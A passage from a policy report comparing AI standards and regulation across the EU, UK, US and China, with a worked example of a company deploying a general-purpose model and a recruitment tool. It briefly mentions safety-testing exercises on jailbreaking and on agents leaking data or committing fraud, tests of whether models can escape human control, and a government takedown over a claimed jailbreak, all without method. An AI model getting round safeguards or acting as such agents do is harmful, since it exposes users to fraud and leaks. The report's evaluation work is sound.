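| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, with both an AI model and people judging the answers |
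| July 2025 | AI agents built on open and closed models | Leaks of sensitive information and fraud, led by Singapore; cybersecurity, led by the UK |

The second exercise covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. How often the AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed also varied. A model could therefore pass in one country and fail in another because of who marked the answers. The participants concluded that testers needed culturally adapted translations, clearer instructions for human reviewers, and more careful checks of the AI judge's prompts.

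Agents make comparison even harder. An agent that fails to commit fraud may have refused, or it may have tried and used a tool wrongly, and a tester has to read the record of its actions to find out which. The result can also depend on how many attempts the tester allows and how much text the agent may generate. The participants in the third exercise therefore concentrated on such problems of method rather than on scoring the models. The list of participating countries did not include the US.

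These exercises provide some of the best evidence on whether laboratories in different countries get the same result from the same AI system. They could also affect how EU law is applied. The AI Office represents the EU in the network and enforces the rules for general-purpose models. If the network agreed on a good method for testing agents, the office could treat it as the state of the art that signatories of the code must match. The method would then have practical force in Europe without a vote in SC 42, CEN or the network.

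### Work led by companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes reports on subjects such as evaluating models for biological and cyber risks, and its members share some information about threats and weaknesses. MLCommons, an association of companies and researchers, publishes AILuminate, a safety benchmark that has more than 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm and gives each system a grade.

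Neither organisation can bind a regulator, but a developer can cite their work as evidence of good practice. Drafters of official texts also often start from such documents, as ETSI's did with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developers know their own models best, but they also have an interest in methods that are cheap and that their models pass, so the work is more useful when outsiders repeat it.

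### Speed and expertise against balance and appeal

The code took just over nine months from the opening meeting to the final text. EN 18286, the quickest of the requested standards, took about two years. This comparison overstates the code's advantage, because the experts did not need the agreement of 34 national bodies and left the hardest technical decisions to the companies. Speed still matters when developers release new models every few months, and the code at least requires its signatories to keep up with better methods.

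The argument from expertise is stronger for frontier models than for recruitment software. Few people outside the large developers and government institutes have tested whether a model can escape human control. JTC 21 was already running late, and adding frontier models would have added to its workload. National bodies could appoint the same specialists, but those specialists have limited time.

The code's effect on national representation differs by country. EU governments approved it through their board, with one representative each, so Luxembourg had a stronger formal position than in CEN. The UK lost the vote that BSI would have had on a European standard, although British experts could comment on the drafts. China lost no formal influence, because SAC has no vote in CEN or CENELEC. Chinese developers could have signed the code, and European rules apply to them whether or not they sign.

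China's absence is a more serious problem for the government network. In February 2025 China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the Western institutes, but it was not among the network's ten members. In SC 42, Chinese experts can write test methods and China can vote on them. If the network is first to settle how to test agents, SC 42 may later receive a nearly finished method that Chinese testers had no part in developing. Excluding China may make it easier for members to share sensitive findings about weapons or cyberattacks, but that is a poor reason to keep China out of work on translation or scoring.

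Standards bodies also have appeal procedures that these routes lack. A national body can appeal against a committee's decision in ISO or IEC, but nobody could appeal against the experts' choices in the code. A developer can decline to sign and defend another method, or challenge a fine in the EU's courts. A trade union or a foreign government that considers the code too weak can do neither. However, ETUC has no vote in JTC 21 either. The AI Office also published every draft of the code, while JTC 21 keeps its working documents private. Corporate Europe Observatory has criticised both processes, and complained that developers of general-purpose models had separate workshops with the experts who wrote the code.

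A text can also start outside the formal system and go through a vote later, as the British government's cybersecurity code did. The Commission could similarly ask CEN and CENELEC to turn the code's evaluation requirements into a standard. The drafters would then have to decide how precisely to specify the test methods, and perhaps the pass marks, that the code leaves to each developer.

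## What follows for companies that deploy worldwide

Companies must comply with the current rules, whether or not a standards committee voted on them. Suppose an American developer with a subsidiary in Dublin sells two products in the EU, the UK, the US and China. One is a general-purpose model, powerful enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules in the EU and under SB 53 in California. The other is a tool, built on that model, that employers use to shortlist job applicants.

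### Two products in four places

The table gives the main documents for each product. Other laws, such as copyright, also apply.

| Product and place | Main document | Who decided it | Evidence to produce | Reuse of evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, EU | AI Act; code of practice | Parliament and Council; independent experts, with approval from the Commission and governments | Safety framework, model report, technical documentation, summary of training data | Evaluations, if they meet the code |
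| Model, UK | No dedicated law; voluntary testing | AI Security Institute and the developer | Access to the model, by agreement | Most of it |
| Model, US | SB 53 | California's legislature | Published safety framework, incident reports | Much of the EU framework |
| Model, China | GB/T 45654; GB 45438 on labelling | SAC and government departments | Samples of training data, question-bank results, labels, filing | Little |
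| Tool, EU | AI Act from December 2027; EN 18286 | Parliament and Council; national standards bodies and the Commission | Records on quality, risk, data and accuracy; self-assessment | Management records and some test results |
| Tool, UK | Equality and data protection law; BS EN 18286 if the company chooses | Parliament; national standards bodies | Data protection impact assessment; a justification if someone sues | Most of the EU records |
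| Tool, US | Anti-discrimination law; New York City's rule on hiring tools | Congress; the city council | In New York, a yearly independent bias audit | The method, but not the population groups |
| Tool, China | Personal information law; filing and labelling rules if applicants use a chatbot | The national legislature; government departments | Impact assessment; labels and filing where they apply | Little |

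EN 18286 is the only text in the table that national standards bodies from several countries voted on, and BSI publishes it unchanged. For the model, the company has no internationally voted text to follow anywhere.

The EU rules for the tool are the most detailed, but they do not apply yet. According to *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the 16-month postponement also covers the use of high-risk systems in employment. European employers may therefore not ask for much evidence before late 2027. Under the Act, the provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own product, so following EN 18286 does not save it an inspection fee, but it does give it the presumption of conformity.

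The Chinese rows assume that the company can launch its own model in China. Apple has instead been looking to run its new assistant, Siri AI, with a local AI partner there, according to Tech2's *Explained*. If the company also used a local partner's model, its recruitment tool would use a different model in China, and the accuracy results from Europe would not apply to the Chinese version.

### What carries over and what does not

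The company can use SC 42's vocabulary in its technical files everywhere, with a note where a legal definition differs. It can also reuse many management records, including job descriptions, training records, logs and the history of changes to the model. The code of practice requires a provider to describe in its safety framework who is responsible for systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidance, these people also need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company can include much of this description in the framework it publishes in California.

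In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under SB 53, which the legislature passed the following month, signing the EU code does not count as compliance.

Bisconti and Galisai propose a way to organise the evidence that would suit several countries, although they wrote it for the EU. A provider keeps one portfolio of test reports and process records, with a matrix that links each item to the legal provision it supports. For a new country, the provider would add a column to the matrix. Bisconti and Galisai also suggest that providers supply a software environment where outsiders can rerun the tests, and state which functions the tests cover. A laboratory in London could then check a result from Dublin without rebuilding the experiment.

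Pass marks are harder to reuse. Suppose the tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, so that the women's rate is 83 per cent of the men's. New York City requires employers to publish this kind of ratio but sets no minimum. American federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 80 per cent as evidence of discrimination, so the tool would have been just above their limit. A British tribunal has no fixed ratio to apply and would ask whether the tool puts women at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the employer can justify that. The company can use the same measurement in each place, but it needs a separate argument about whether the result is acceptable.

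The company cannot simply repeat the New York audit with European applicants, because it may not be able to use the same kinds of data. The audit compares applicants by sex and by the racial and ethnic categories in US federal employment reports. EU law treats data on ethnicity as sensitive, and a provider can use them to detect bias only under strict conditions.

The company also has to write new test sets for each language. Translating a misspelled German CV into Chinese does not produce a useful test, because people make different mistakes when they type Chinese. For a Chinese filing, the question bank must also cover China's political system and history, which no European or American test of a hiring tool would include.

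### One version, several versions, or staying out

A company that builds to the strictest rule has one product to maintain. This works for logging, security and documentation, where extra work for one regulator rarely conflicts with another's rules. The approach fails for content, because a model that met China's rules on political speech would be unattractive to customers elsewhere.

Frontier safety frameworks are probably the best recent example of this strategy. Developers such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU code, and training a separate model for Europe would be expensive. If a developer tests a model for biological risks before releasing it in the EU, customers elsewhere get the same tested model. However, many developers had published such frameworks before the code existed, so it is hard to say how much the EU changed.

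A company that offers regional versions of its product can meet conflicting requirements and avoid applying costly rules where they are not compulsory. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services. But a company with regional versions has to maintain each one and keep it in the right market. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* reports, for example, that Apple Intelligence features briefly went live in China without approval in March 2026.

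Apple has also withheld a product, announcing in June 2026 that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year, though it would come to Macs there. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, which it says would force it to give rival assistants unsafe access to users' data. Apple says the Commission rejected its offer of a special intermediary for European devices, to be phased in over 18 months. Apple has an interest in blaming the law, and The Next Web cites the Free Software Foundation Europe's finding that none of 56 formal requests for access under the law had led Apple to develop a new solution. Neither the AI Act nor a technical standard caused the delay.

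GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the research behind the figures of 11 and 7 per cent that Smith cites, has the broadest evidence on delays. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of 68 delays and non-releases, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. EU users also waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, though developers could build on it immediately.

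GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release. The Act's rules for these models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. GovAI also had to infer the companies' reasons from public sources. But delays have become less common, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

A company's home government can also interrupt supply. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered it and the more restricted Mythos offline worldwide, citing a claimed jailbreak. None of the three strategies would have protected a recruitment tool built on Fable 5.

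### The Brussels effect

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe without treaties or coercion. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* distinguishes two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies apply an EU rule everywhere because one process is simpler than two, as many websites did with cookie consent. In the *de jure* form, other governments pass similar laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term, argued that the *de facto* form depends partly on whether a company can easily split its product by market. The training of a large model is harder to split this way than the paperwork for a hiring tool.

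The main new evidence for the effect in AI is a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of disclosures by 2,973 companies. Hajdari (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47 per cent of the companies that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. American companies make up 35 per cent of that non-EU group, the largest share of any country.

The headline share of 47 per cent makes the effect look larger than it is. Only 13 per cent of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 per cent of those cited the Act. The 47 per cent is therefore roughly 96 companies, about 3 per cent of the sample. Hajdari's article also opens with the claim that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a foreign headquarters does not by itself exempt them. The Act covers foreign providers that sell in the EU, and many of the companies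 are technology firms that do. A company that is legally required to comply is an example of voluntary spread only if it also applies the rule to customers outside the EU.

Developers rarely mention the AI Act when they share their work. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The search covered more than 4.2 million description pages, over a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, up to September 2026. Two people checked the matches by hand, which left just over 1,500 genuine mentions in English. Most statements about compliance concerned who was responsible, often the downstream user, and few explained how anyone had complied.

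This is fairly good evidence against a broad change in how developers document their work. It is weaker evidence against the Brussels effect, because many projects on the platform are small experiments that the Act does not cover, and developers can comply without naming the law.

Governments have copied the EU's AI Act less than they copied its data protection law. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. This count may be too strict, because South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also puts special duties on high-impact uses.

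For technical standards, the effect is mostly still to come. The Commission cited the first AI Act standard only in October 2026, so companies have had little time to apply it outside Europe. BSI's edition is not an example of the effect, because BSI had to publish it. An American or Chinese employer asking its suppliers to follow EN 18286 would be better evidence.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

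Several leading developers already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management. CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls it "AI's first global trust mark" and names six holders.

| Company | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Selected AI services |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
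| IBM | The management system for its Granite language models |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models |

The descriptions for Google Cloud, Anthropic, Microsoft and IBM come from the companies' own announcements, including Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. OpenAI's comes from its security page, as quoted in Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*. Bright Defense sells compliance services, so it benefits if more customers demand certificates.

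A certificate shows that an outside auditor found that the company's process for identifying and managing AI risks met the standard. As CEPA points out, it does not guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude. Google Cloud notes that the standard does not require specific AI controls. Two certified companies may therefore have quite different safeguards.

Because the European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act, the certificate gives no presumption of conformity for either the model or the recruitment tool. The company can still reuse the underlying records for EN 18286 and show the certificate to customers in all four markets. A customer should check the certificate's scope, because a certificate for a cloud service does not cover a hiring tool that another firm runs on it.

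### What compliance costs

According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the Commission estimated incremental costs of €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems. These figures exclude work that a company would have done anyway.

An older estimate of compliance costs has a clearer method. In a 2021 study for the Commission, before the Act was final, researchers led by Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, broke each requirement into tasks, estimated the hours and multiplied them by a wage. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, meeting five requirements would cost €29,277, with accuracy and robustness making up over a third of that. A company with no quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

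The Center for Data Innovation used that study to warn that a small firm might pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, and that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers objected that most AI systems would not be high-risk and that many companies already had quality management. Both sides had interests at stake, since the Commission paid for the first study and wanted to pass the law, and the center belongs to a think tank that takes money from technology companies.

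The 2021 figures all predate the standards. When the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, they acknowledged that the delays had made the burden "heavier than expected". The estimates also cover only the EU, so they do not show how much a company would save if the UK, the US and China accepted the same evidence.

The fixed costs matter most for small firms. A company with 20 high-risk products that paid the 2021 price for a quality management system would spend €9,650 to €16,500 per product, while a company with one product would bear the whole amount. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments simplify documentation for small and mid-sized companies. The simplification does not reduce the cost of testing.

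### Taking part in writing the rules

To try to influence the texts it will have to follow, the company needs people on the American mirror committee, on the Irish one through its Dublin subsidiary and, if it has a Chinese subsidiary, in a TC260 working group. These seats don't give it a vote on the code of practice or on SB 53, so it also needs lawyers who can respond to public consultations.

A large company can have the same engineer follow one robustness test through all these bodies, but a small firm usually has to choose one body. If an engineer spends one day a week on standards, a firm of ten people gives up 2 per cent of its working time, while a firm of 10,000 gives up 0.002 per cent.

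The European Commission pays for some participation through the StandICT fellowship programme, which has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts, an average of less than €8,000 each. That helps with travel but is far below the cost of following a standard for two years. The next call for applications will focus on AI and harmonised standards. A small firm can also comment through its national body during the public enquiry, although by then the drafters have settled the structure of the text.

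Small firms also depend on other companies' documentation. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on a downloaded model needs to know how the model's developer tested it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study of 100 model description pages on Hugging Face, which found that technical details were usually present but information on safety and interpretability was largely missing. If that information is missing, the firm must run the tests itself or choose another model. The developer in the worked example avoids this problem because it built both products.

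### Duplicated paperwork and different tests

If the same specialists write the documents and run the tests, a fourth version of the risk file takes time away from testing. Direct evidence of this is scarce, though the Thomson Reuters Foundation's findings are consistent with it. Companies that cite the AI Act tend to have plans and board oversight, but only 12.4 per cent of all the companies require a person to review individual AI decisions. Hajdari adds that even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. But writing a policy takes less work than running a check, so companies might neglect the checks even if they had only one set of documents to prepare.

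Different tests can improve safety when they cover different failures. *EADC* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating language models against several countries' laws, treats European and Chinese rules as complementary. Its European part emphasises fundamental rights and opaque decisions, while its Chinese part includes false information, data security and algorithmic discrimination. This supports testing against both, though it does not show how many more defects a company would find.

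For example, New York's audit of the recruitment tool covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so the tool could pass while rejecting most applicants over 50. China's standard for generative AI lists age discrimination among its risks. If the company tested its model for a Chinese filing and found a bias against older people, it could check the tool for the same bias and correct it in all four markets.

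Using defects found in China to improve the American product depends on the two teams sharing their results, and on both products using the same model. If the company used a local partner's model in China, a defect found there would be little help in finding problems with the tool it sells in New York or Dublin. Regional versions can therefore leave a company paying for several tests but getting few of the safety benefits.
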